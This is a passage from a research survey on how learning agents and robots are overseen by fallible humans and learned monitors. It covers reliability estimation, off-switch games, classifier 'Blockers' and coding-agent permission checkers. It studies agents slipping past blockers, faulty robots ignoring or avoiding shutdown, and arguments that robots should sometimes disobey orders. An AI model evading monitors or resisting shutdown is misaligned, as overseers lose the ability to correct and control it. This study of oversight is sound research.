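The simulated supervisors were programs that understood each robot's situation at once, switched without delay and stayed for at least five steps. If each switch took 30 steps, as in the earlier example of the overseer's burden, five steps of help would take 35 steps of the supervisor's time. Little is known about how the robots' behaviour could reduce this loss. Zhou and Hong (2026) note in *Attune* that designers lack empirical guidance on how a robot should act to attract or release an operator's attention, and gaze patterns varied in their user study.

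Scoring each robot separately has a further weakness. For their model of software agents, Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on each task alone is always optimal. They give an example with three tasks:

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only agents A and B, the person should answer A first, at an expected total cost of 6.100 instead of 6.135. When agent C joins them, the person should answer B first, at an expected total cost of 7.360 instead of 7.650. A can search in the meantime, and if it succeeds, the person is free to answer C.

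The proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. If two agents can only wait for the person, the extra cost is the smaller of their two delay costs, divided by *a*. On 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the costs and probabilities are known. With a fallible supervisor, an agent could wait in the queue and still receive a wrong answer.

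A large fleet can also improve without further human corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that start from a policy trained on demonstrations and interventions, then learn from their own successful runs. When a run fails, the program takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and searches successful runs for similar moments. The shared policy then trains more often on what the robots did in those moments. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, over 120 trials on robots that had not collected training data.

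People still had to mark each run as a success or failure and reset the scene, so their work grew with the number of runs. Their labeling errors could still affect the policy, because a failed run marked as a success would add its actions to the examples the robots imitate.

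## Estimating the overseer's reliability and deciding when to defer

An agent must decide how much weight to give an overseer's answer. The right weight depends on how often the overseer is correct, which the agent seldom knows in advance. An agent that overestimates this rate adopts the overseer's mistakes with too much confidence, and one that underestimates it wastes good advice.

### From judgements to probabilities

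*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats each human judgement as noisy evidence about which action is best. After the agent acts, the overseer may label the action "right" or "wrong". Earlier methods usually turned such labels into rewards, and someone had to tune their size for each task. Policy shaping uses the labels to change the agent's choice of action directly.

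The algorithm, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability C, so the margin between the correct label and the incorrect one is 2C − 1. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely to be best as not before any labels arrived, the probability that it is best is now

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With a surplus of three and C = 0.8, this probability is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98%. With C = 0.6, it is 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or about 77%. An agent that assumes C = 0.8 when the true value is 0.6 therefore estimates a 2% risk of error when the actual risk is 23%. At the true value, it would need a surplus of about ten to justify 98% confidence.

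Advise multiplies these probabilities by the agent's own, which come from trial and error, and rescales the result. Suppose the agent's experience gives "left" a 10% chance of being best and "right" 90%, but the overseer's labels favour "left" by three. The combined probability for "left" is 88% if C is 0.8 and 27% if C is 0.6, so an agent that assumes 0.8 when the true value is 0.6 will favour "left" when it should favour "right".

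Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated overseer on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. Even when only 55% of the labels were correct, the agent learned faster than one without labels. They then fixed C, the true rate of correct labels, at 0.8 and gave the agent a wrong estimate of it. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as slowly as without labels. With an estimate of 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value, although they warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

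The formula allows only for random errors. If a systematic error leads the overseer to label the same wrong action "right" five times, an agent that assumes C = 0.8 calculates a 99.9% probability that the action is right.

### Checking advice against rewards

An agent that earns rewards can use them to estimate an overseer's reliability. Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, in *Should I Trust You?*, do this for separate decisions with a method called CLUE (Cautiously Learning with Unreliable Experts). The agent compares each piece of advice with its own estimates of what the actions are worth. If x out of n pieces look right, the estimated reliability is

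(x + 1) / (n + 2)

The added numbers again stand for one imaginary answer of each kind, so eight out of ten gives an estimate of 0.75 and 80 out of 100 gives 0.79. If one overseer has advised on the current situation, the agent follows the advice with a probability equal to that overseer's estimate and otherwise chooses for itself.

With several overseers, CLUE multiplies the probabilities of their answers, assuming each action in turn is best. Suppose two overseers, each with a reliability of 0.6, recommend action A, and a third with a reliability of 0.9 recommends B, the only other action. The product is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 for A and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 for B, so B has an 80% probability of being best. Even an overseer who is nearly always wrong is useful, because their advice helps to rule actions out.

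The researchers tested CLUE on 100 randomly generated problems, each with 1,024 situations and eight actions. With an overseer who was always wrong, CLUE did about as well as an agent without advice, while an agent that followed all advice never found the best policy. With an overseer who was always right, CLUE learned faster than without advice but more slowly than the agent that followed everything. It learned faster still from a panel of seven simulated overseers, whose reliability it estimated as follows after 80,000 decisions:

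| True reliability | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE's estimate | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The ranking is correct, but the estimates are too cautious at both ends. One likely reason is that the agent judged the early advice before it knew much about the task.

Like EDGE, CLUE can detect consistent mistakes through the task reward. But it keeps only one reliability estimate per overseer, unlike methods that weight corrections state by state. If an overseer is right in 90% of situations and always wrong in the rest, the agent will keep following the bad advice most of the time. Love and colleagues acknowledge that real carers or nurses have different areas of expertise and may become less reliable as they tire.

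### Learning from repeated answers and disagreement

Without a reward, the agent can look for patterns in the answers themselves. People's errors are rarely spread evenly, because a nearly correct action is easier to approve by mistake than a terrible one. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, model the probability that a person approves of an action as

μ · e^(−d²/(2σ²))

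Here d is the distance from the action the person prefers, μ is how often they approve of that action, and σ is how tolerant they are of other actions. With μ = 0.9 and σ = 1, they approve 90% of the time at a distance of 0, 55% at 1 and 12% at 2. The algorithm alternates between estimating the preferred action and adjusting σ to fit the observed approval rates.

In one test, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats by choosing among six positions. The method outperformed one that assumed people approve only of the best action. But the method finds the action the person prefers, which may not be the best one.

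When several overseers label the same actions, their disagreements also contain information. If two overseers make independent errors, they agree with probability

C₁C₂ + (1 − C₁)(1 − C₂)

Three overseers give three pairwise agreement rates, which are enough to narrow their reliabilities to two possible sets. If the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%, their reliabilities are either 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. To choose the first set, the agent needs some further reason to believe that the overseers are mostly right.

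*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* extended Advise to overseers with different skill levels. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) estimates each overseer's C during training. Its algorithm alternates between estimating C from its current beliefs about the best actions and updating those beliefs with the new estimates. It starts from the policy the agent has learned from rewards, which gives it evidence independent of the overseers.

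In a game based on Pac-Man, an agent that assumed C = 0.8 did poorly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. An agent that estimated C did well in every case. However, the agent that assumed 0.8 got the best result when that value was correct, so estimating C reduces performance when a good value is already available.

Erskine and colleagues also tested the method on insulin dosing for three simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Four simulated overseers, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, labelled some of the agent's actions. The table shows the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range during training:

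| Simulated patient | No labels | Labels on random actions | Labels where the agent was least sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having labels at all, and choosing the questions well added five to eight points. The test had no version that treated all four overseers as equally reliable, so it does not show how much the reliability estimates contributed.

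### When overseers share a mistake

Agreement is evidence of reliability only if the overseers err independently. Suppose two overseers are each right 60% of the time but always give the same answer, perhaps because they had the same training. A third, independent overseer is right 90% of the time. Each of the first two agrees with the third in 58% of cases. Solving the same equations gives an estimated reliability of 1 for the first two and 0.58 for the third, so the agent almost ignores its best overseer.

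Shared errors also inflate confidence when the reliabilities are known. If three overseers with C = 0.8 copy one another, their unanimous answer is right 80% of the time, but the formula in Advise treats their answers as independent and gives 98%.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show how sharply the outcome can depend on the majority. Their overseers compare two recorded runs and pick the better one. The algorithm, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a reward R for each run and a trust value α for each overseer, who prefers run i to run j with probability

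1 / (1 + e^(−α(R_i − R_j)))

The agent trusts an overseer whose α is positive, ignores one whose α is near 0, and reverses the answers of one whose α is negative. But if every R and every α changes sign, all the probabilities stay the same, so the answers cannot distinguish the right reward from its exact opposite. The researchers start with all rewards at 0 and all trust values equal, so that the majority determines the sign.

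TriTrust-PBRL found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable overseers and one who always preferred the worse option, but never when three of the four overseers had reversed preferences. In a simulated robot task with the first mix of overseers, it reached about 85% success, while a method that trusted all four equally stayed near zero. When overseers with reversed preferences were in the majority, extra comparisons did not bring the usual improvement.

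Real overseers are unlikely to be wrong about everything, but a majority can easily share one misconception. The overseer who notices the mistake then looks unreliable. Hosseini and colleagues add that a dissenter may simply want something different, and reversing their answers would then override a legitimate preference.

### Mistakes and preferences can look the same

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot separate what people want from how they err using behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

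Suppose an operator always presses a memory card in at an angle. At least three explanations fit:

- The operator wants the card at an angle and is good at achieving it.
- The operator wants the card straight and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- The operator wants nothing in particular and presses at an angle out of habit.

The same construction works for any behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the observed actions from it. The proof assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer doesn't help.

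Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. If the program assumes that the person wants whatever they do, it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of human goals and biases is longer because it contains information about which actions were mistakes. The explanation with the opposite reward is about as simple as the realistic one, since it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner. These comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined precisely what counts as reasonable.

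An agent that optimises the wrong reward can incur a large loss. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function consistent with the overseer's behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

Despite this result, an agent can still learn from fallible people if it starts with assumptions about them that it cannot learn from observation. Advise assumes that labels are right more often than wrong, TriTrust-PBRL assumes that most overseers are reliable, and CLUE assumes that the reward measures what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions and that researchers could build them into an agent.

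### The off-switch game

An agent's estimate of the overseer's reliability also affects whether it should let the overseer stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose objective is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0.

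Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and the human judges correctly with probability q. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot defers, a good action goes ahead with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so deferring is worth

0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = q − 0.4

This value exceeds 0.2 only if q is greater than 0.6. A human who is right 90% of the time raises it to 0.5, while one who is right 55% of the time lowers it to 0.15. Whenever the human gives a single answer and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the robot should defer only to someone more accurate than itself.

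Unequal stakes again make a less accurate human worth consulting. If the action is good with probability 0.95 but a bad one has a reward of −10, deferring is better whenever the human's accuracy q exceeds about 0.66.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, a robot does at least as well by deferring as by acting without asking or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U, the action's value to the human, could be positive or negative. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

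They also analyse a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means a less rational human. In the case with U = ±1, q is 0.73 if β is 1, so the robot defers, and 0.58 if β is 3, so it acts. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² · (average slope) − |μ| · P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

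The slope is how quickly the chance of permission rises with U. The first term is the benefit of having a human who responds to the action's real value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

Designers could encourage the robot to defer by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. In one study's simulations, the robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss in value from excess uncertainty grew with the number of actions to choose from.

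Later versions of the game add costs and private information. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), asking has a cost for the robot and checking has a cost for the human, so asking is worthwhile only if the expected improvement covers both. In the first example, that improvement is 0.3 when q = 0.9. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that avoiding shutdown may be the best choice for a robot with information the human lacks, even if the human is perfectly rational. Limited communication between the two can make the robot defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind obeys shutdown requests under certain conditions, including that the human never requests a needless shutdown. The overseers measured in robot experiments did not meet this condition.

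### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question of when to defer from off switches to orders of every kind. A human orders an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot does not know what the human values but can infer it from the orders so far.

A robot with a correct model provably earns at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys, and more unless the human's orders are always optimal. It gains because it can use earlier orders to recognise a mistake in the present one. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot's advantage was eventually larger when the human was less rational, but it took longer to appear because each order revealed less about what the human wanted. As the robot learned, it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were right.

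The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. For example, if a cleaning robot's model includes speed and energy use but not noise, its owner's order to slow down near a sleeping baby looks like a mistake. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features did less harm because they made robots more obedient, and these robots still did better than those that always obeyed.

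Milli and colleagues propose a trial period, ten orders long in their experiment, during which the robot always obeys. For each order, the robot checks whether a model fitted to that order alone would give the same action. A model with the right features almost always passes this test. If the robot's model often fails, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. They recommend that robots "err on the side of obedience" until their models are better.

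### When the agent's own model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that a robot cannot be relied on to notice its own errors. The proofs assume that the robot may be uncertain about human values but is not mistaken about them, and a shutdown button matters most when that assumption is false.

Carey illustrates this with a game in which a safe action earns 1 and a risky action either earns 2 or loses 50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which outcome the risky action will have. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function, so the robot calculates that the risky action earns either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average result by 2.5 per game. Since no game can earn more than 2, the human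 does better not to play.

An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on. If the designers force the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that ignores the order. This earns a payoff of 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest. However, a faulty robot still has a reason to avoid situations in which the switch works, if it can.

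The trial period has a similar weakness. Suppose the human always picks the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats them as the same action and always carries out the worse one. The robot predicts every order perfectly, passes the test, and then does the wrong thing indefinitely. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

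Milli and colleagues agree with Carey that a wrong model can make disobedience harmful, but they differ on whether the robot's own checks are enough protection. The first off-switch example allows a rough comparison between deferring too much and deferring too little. A robot forced to defer to a human who is right only half the time earns 0.1 per decision instead of 0.2. A robot that wrongly believes its action is 95% likely to be good, and so overrules a human who is right 90% of the time, earns 0.2 instead of 0.5. Overconfidence loses three times as much reward here as deferring to a human who guesses. The comparison reverses if the human is wrong often enough, since deferring to one who is right only 10% of the time earns −0.3 instead of 0.2.

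## Training a classifier to replace the overseer

An agent that learns when to defer takes up less of the overseer's time, but a human still has to be available. Saunders and colleagues tried to limit human oversight to the first few hours. A human first blocks dangerous actions while a program records each decision. A classifier then learns to make the same decisions and takes over from the human.

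### Three Atari games

The record of each step contains the game image, the agent's proposed action and a label showing whether the human blocked that action. The classifier, called the Blocker, is a neural network that scores each pair of image and action from 0 to 1. It blocks any action that scores above a threshold, and the agent receives a penalty, as it did when the human blocked an action.

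Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. They picked only outcomes that an overseer can prevent at the last moment without being good at the game. Two of the researchers did the blocking, which took a little over four hours with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | "Catastrophe" | What happened to a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
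|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up instead | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent made the same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | The agent had to choose again | One death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

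Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

The Blocker has to stay on permanently. Comparison agents that continued without blocking after the human phase never stopped causing catastrophes, even though they received a large penalty for each one. Once an agent learns to avoid a mistake, it no longer sees examples of it, and its network gradually forgets the penalty. After one agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

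### Wrong labels in Road Runner

Road Runner has a flaw in its scoring. If the agent dies at the right moment on level 1, it repeats part of the level and earns more points than it would on level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer. The Blocker did not stop this, presumably because the position was unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

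The researchers rechecked the labels on the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, and the corrections took less than a tenth of the original labelling time. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, so part of the fall may be due to luck in which exploits the agent found.

A few wrong labels can do this much damage because dangerous examples are scarce. In the Pong data, only about 120 of 20,000 frames showed an attempted catastrophe. If an overseer had mistakenly labeled 20 of them safe, 99.9% of all labels would still have been right, but a sixth of the labels on dangerous examples would have been wrong.

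Saunders and colleagues found labeling mistakes by reviewing whole episodes and by checking frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human label. Checking disagreements works well for random errors, because correct labels on similar frames outweigh one wrong label. It works badly for systematic errors, because if the overseer always overlooks the same danger, the Blocker learns to overlook it too and won't disagree with the label.

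### Why a learning agent finds the gaps

A classifier's accuracy on past data can greatly overstate how well it will restrain an agent that is still learning. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to die for extra points, and the Blocker recognises 999 of them. An agent that tried them at random would get past the Blocker once in 1,000 attempts. A learning agent is penalised for the 999 and rewarded for the one that works, so after enough attempts to find that one, it ends up using it every time, even with no intention to deceive.

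An agent has the strongest incentive to get past the classifier when the forbidden action earns reward. Pong gives no points for entering the forbidden zone, so an agent has no reason to keep trying to enter it. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further rounds of labelling as the agent's behaviour changes.

*Look Before You Leap* (2021) extends the scheme by training several Blockers, with different starting weights and training sequences, to estimate how uncertain their predictions are. It also simulates the agent's next few steps in a learned model of the environment, and a planning program replaces the agent's action if the predicted chance of catastrophe is too high. Looking ahead can help when the overseer must act early to prevent a catastrophe. Training more Blockers does not help with a systematic labelling error, because they all learn the same error.

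### Missed catastrophes and needless blocks

A low threshold catches more catastrophes but also blocks more safe actions. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting very low and raising the threshold until the agent can learn the game.

Needless blocks make up a larger share of all blocks as the agent improves. Suppose the agent attempts a catastrophic action once in 100,000 steps, and the Blocker wrongly stops 1% of safe actions. The Blocker then stops about 1,000 safe actions for every catastrophic one. The penalties for these blocks discourage the agent from taking those safe actions again.

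Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this trade-off in a coding agent. A language model checks commands in two stages before they run. The first stage decides quickly and errs towards blocking, and the second reconsiders whatever the first blocked.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

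In 10,000 ordinary actions, the second stage cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

### How much human time the labels take

The human time C needed to train a Blocker is the average time t to judge one observation, multiplied by the number of observations. Most observations are safe, but the classifier needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, N. If one observation in ρ shows an attempted catastrophe, the human has to judge ρ × N observations to collect them:

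C = t × ρ × N

Saunders and colleagues work this out for two Pong agents, one new and one that has already learned to avoid the forbidden zone in a similar game:

| | New agent | Agent that is already careful |
|---|---|---|
| Time per observation, t | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Observations per catastrophe, ρ | 166 | 100,000 |
| Catastrophes needed, N | 120 | 120 |
| Human time, C | 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours | 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days |

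The 111-day figure is based on someone watching 24 hours a day. The careful agent takes 600 times as long to oversee because it so rarely does anything worth labelling. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to explore many rooms, the researchers estimate that someone would have to watch for at least a year before the agent had reached every ledge it could fall from.

One way to collect examples faster is to make the agent encounter danger sooner. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After a human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier and rarely went near the other two, so collecting enough examples would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The researchers avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre and some on the right.

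The formula assumes that the human's labels are correct. If an overseer misses a quarter of the catastrophes at random, collecting 120 correctly labeled catastrophes takes a third longer, and the 40 missed ones are labeled safe in the data.

### Learning when people step in

Later systems apply the same idea to takeovers by learning to predict when a person would step in. In Cai and colleagues' Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), the expert watches only the first one or two runs, and the program then decides when to request help.

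AIM trains a network to predict when the agent needs help. The target is −1 for the expert's action in a state, and +1 for the agent's action if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. A second training term spreads these scores to earlier steps, so that the agent can ask for help before it gets into trouble. It asks when its proposed action scores above the cutoff for the top 5% of scores on its own past steps.

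In a driving simulator, with a limit of 2,000 steps of expert attention, AIM's agents completed 82% of routes, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger's, 61% for HG-DAgger's and 84% for the expert. HG-DAgger collected only about 900 corrections because the expert spent the remaining steps watching the agent. The expert was a trained program, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it behaves correctly. AIM requests help whenever the agent's action differs from the expert's, even if the agent's is better.

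Real people are harder to predict, partly because they supervise in different ways. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) distinguishes four styles among users of a web-browsing agent, from hands-off supervision to full takeover. Language models trained on 400 recorded sessions predicted interventions 61.4% to 63.4% better than models without this training. Users rated web agents 36.8% more useful when the agents used these predictions.

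*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fits a small classifier to a single developer, updating it each time the developer approves or denies an action by the coding agent. The classifier uses 13 features, such as the size of the change and the number of earlier denials. A few approvals in one part of the code make the agent less likely to ask for approval there again.

The test used invented decisions from a cautious developer and a permissive one. For the cautious developer, the agent checked in on six of 11 operations, including all four that a language model used as a judge classified as needing a check-in. For the permissive developer, it checked in on four, although the judge classified none as needing one. Hedwig also treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer check-ins. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, so a developer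 who approves without reading could easily train Hedwig to stop checking in.

### Stepping in when progress stalls

A program can also decide when to intervene without copying a person's timing. UniIntervene (June 2026), by Deng, Gao and colleagues, estimates a robot's progress through its task on a scale from 0 to 1. It intervenes roughly when progress over the last eight steps, weighted towards the most recent, averages less than 0.005 per step. A second network then steers the arm towards a promising state from an earlier run. Teegavarapu and colleagues observed that people also tended to step in when a robot's progress stalled.

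On five robot tasks, UniIntervene cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%. It also raised the average success rate from 81% to 88%.

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, a program that uses hand-written rules and a single demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the program guides it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The program stops helping once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten interventions. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL reached 100% success at least as fast as HIL-SERL did with a human, but the objects always started in the same place in this comparison.

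### UniIntervene++

The rules in AutoSERL and the networks in UniIntervene stay the same while the robot improves. UniIntervene++ (October 2026), by Lin and colleagues, learns when to intervene, how to help and when to return control during the robot's own training. A network called the scheduler repeatedly chooses who controls the arm for the next stretch:

- the robot's own policy;
- trajectory correction, which steers the arm towards a point on a successful demonstration; or
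- CodePolicy, a program for the task that combines movements and gripper actions, using estimates of where the objects are.

The scheduler learns the value of each choice by reinforcement learning. Its reward for a stretch of k steps is

task reward − cost of calling for help − cost of duration

The task reward is discounted over time, and there is no help penalty for choosing the robot's own policy. The value of a choice also includes the discounted value of the state it leads to. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, assisted attempts succeed 90% of the time, and each call for help subtracts 0.1. Ignoring duration and discounting, the scheduler should return control once the robot succeeds by itself more than 80% of the time.

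The scheduler can detect this improvement only when the robot acts without help, so UniIntervene++ withholds help at regular intervals. The robot passes each of these tests if it advances far enough along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next unassisted period, while straying too far or a safety failure shortens it. A robot that finds a better but different route can fail, but this affects only the length of the unassisted periods, not the scheduler's reward.

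Lin and colleagues compared the systems on five tasks, with 60 trials per task after training:

| | Success rate | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Under UniIntervene++, people or programs still controlled the robot for 56% of the training steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL, but programs provided nearly all of this help. On a task of moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, as its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%.

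Much of the result depends on CodePolicy. The full system succeeded in 88% and 85% of trials on the two tasks tested. Without CodePolicy, the robot never succeeded on either task. Without trajectory correction, success fell to 50% and 47%. Choosing between the three controllers at random, with fixed probabilities, gave 75% and 80%. Learning when to use each controller therefore helped, but less than having a program that could already do much of the task. Human effort moves from steering the robot to preparing that program, and this work is not included in the measure of human control.

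### Whose errors the new overseer inherits

A learned overseer can make mistakes of its own and also reproduce those in whatever it learned from:

| Overseer | Basis for its decisions | Mistakes it can inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker | One person's blocks | Dangers that person overlooked |
| AIM | The expert's actions | The expert's bad habits, which it treats as the standard |
| Hedwig | One developer's approvals | Approvals given without reading |
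| UniIntervene | Progress in earlier runs | Detours in successful runs, which count as progress |
| AutoSERL | One demonstration and fixed rules | No answer to failures the demonstration did not include |
| UniIntervene++ | Task reward, a demonstration and a program | False success signals and faults in the program |

On the ring task, AutoSERL responded poorly when the gripper closed without catching the ring. It returned the arm to the demonstrated path and continued with an empty gripper, whereas CodePolicy in UniIntervene++ opened the gripper and tried again. UniIntervene++ can also learn from the reward that one kind of help works badly and stop choosing it. The Blocker can't use reward to correct itself in this way because it learns only from the human's labels.

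An overseer can also be wrong because nobody told it the rules. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checkers in three coding agents on tasks such as deleting old files. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond what the researchers assumed the user had allowed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files.

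Stronger models did not reliably help. A more capable classifier cannot recover a limit that the person never expressed. Stating the rules cut the miss rates to between 8% and 26% and also reduced needless blocks. This is a best case, because the researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answer key.

### What remains for people to do

In UniIntervene++, a person can still override the robot when it enters an unsafe state, which happened mainly early in training. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and people controlled the arm for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But if someone has to be ready to step in throughout, the system still requires up to 131 minutes of their attention. In AutoSERL's experiments, people also marked whether each attempt had succeeded, so the reward still depended on their judgement.

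Claude Code's checker returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This catches an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but not a dangerous action that the checker approves, since only blocked actions count towards the limits. Anthropic advises against using the checker in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the overseer take breaks while the agent is in familiar states and calling them back when it reaches a new one. To prevent every catastrophe, the program that calls them must detect every new danger and either block the action itself or make sure a person is watching. Where there is time, it can hold any unfamiliar action until a person has judged it.

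## Guarantees when mistakes cannot be undone

When the Blocker missed a catastrophe in Road Runner, the agent lost a life and the game went on. Most proofs about learning agents likewise assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that it returns to the start after each episode. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms with such guarantees keep exploring at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Falling into traps may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot.

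### One fatal action out of two

Suppose an agent has two buttons. In one world, button A earns 1 at every step, while button B leads to a trap where every later reward is 0. In another world, the buttons are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in until it presses a button, so it must press A first with the same probability p in both. It falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, and one of these is at least 1/2. Over T steps, any agent therefore loses about T/2 or more on average in at least one of the worlds.

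Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They note that some definitions of regret fail to capture it because they compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. Once the agent is in the trap, all actions are equally useless, so it incurs no further regret.

If the overseer knows the right button, the agent needs only one query. It watches which button the overseer presses and presses the same one from then on. But the overseer answers by pressing a button, so a wrong answer takes effect at once and cannot be undone. The agent therefore cannot safely ask many times and follow the majority, as it could if mistakes were recoverable.

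Three lines of theory prove that an agent can learn with an overseer's help when mistakes cannot be undone, but each requires different things of the overseer.

### An overseer who never enters a trap

In Kosoy's scheme, the agent either acts or delegates the step to the overseer, whom she calls the advisor. After delegating, it sees what the overseer did and what happened next. The overseer has to be "ε-sane", which means that in every state

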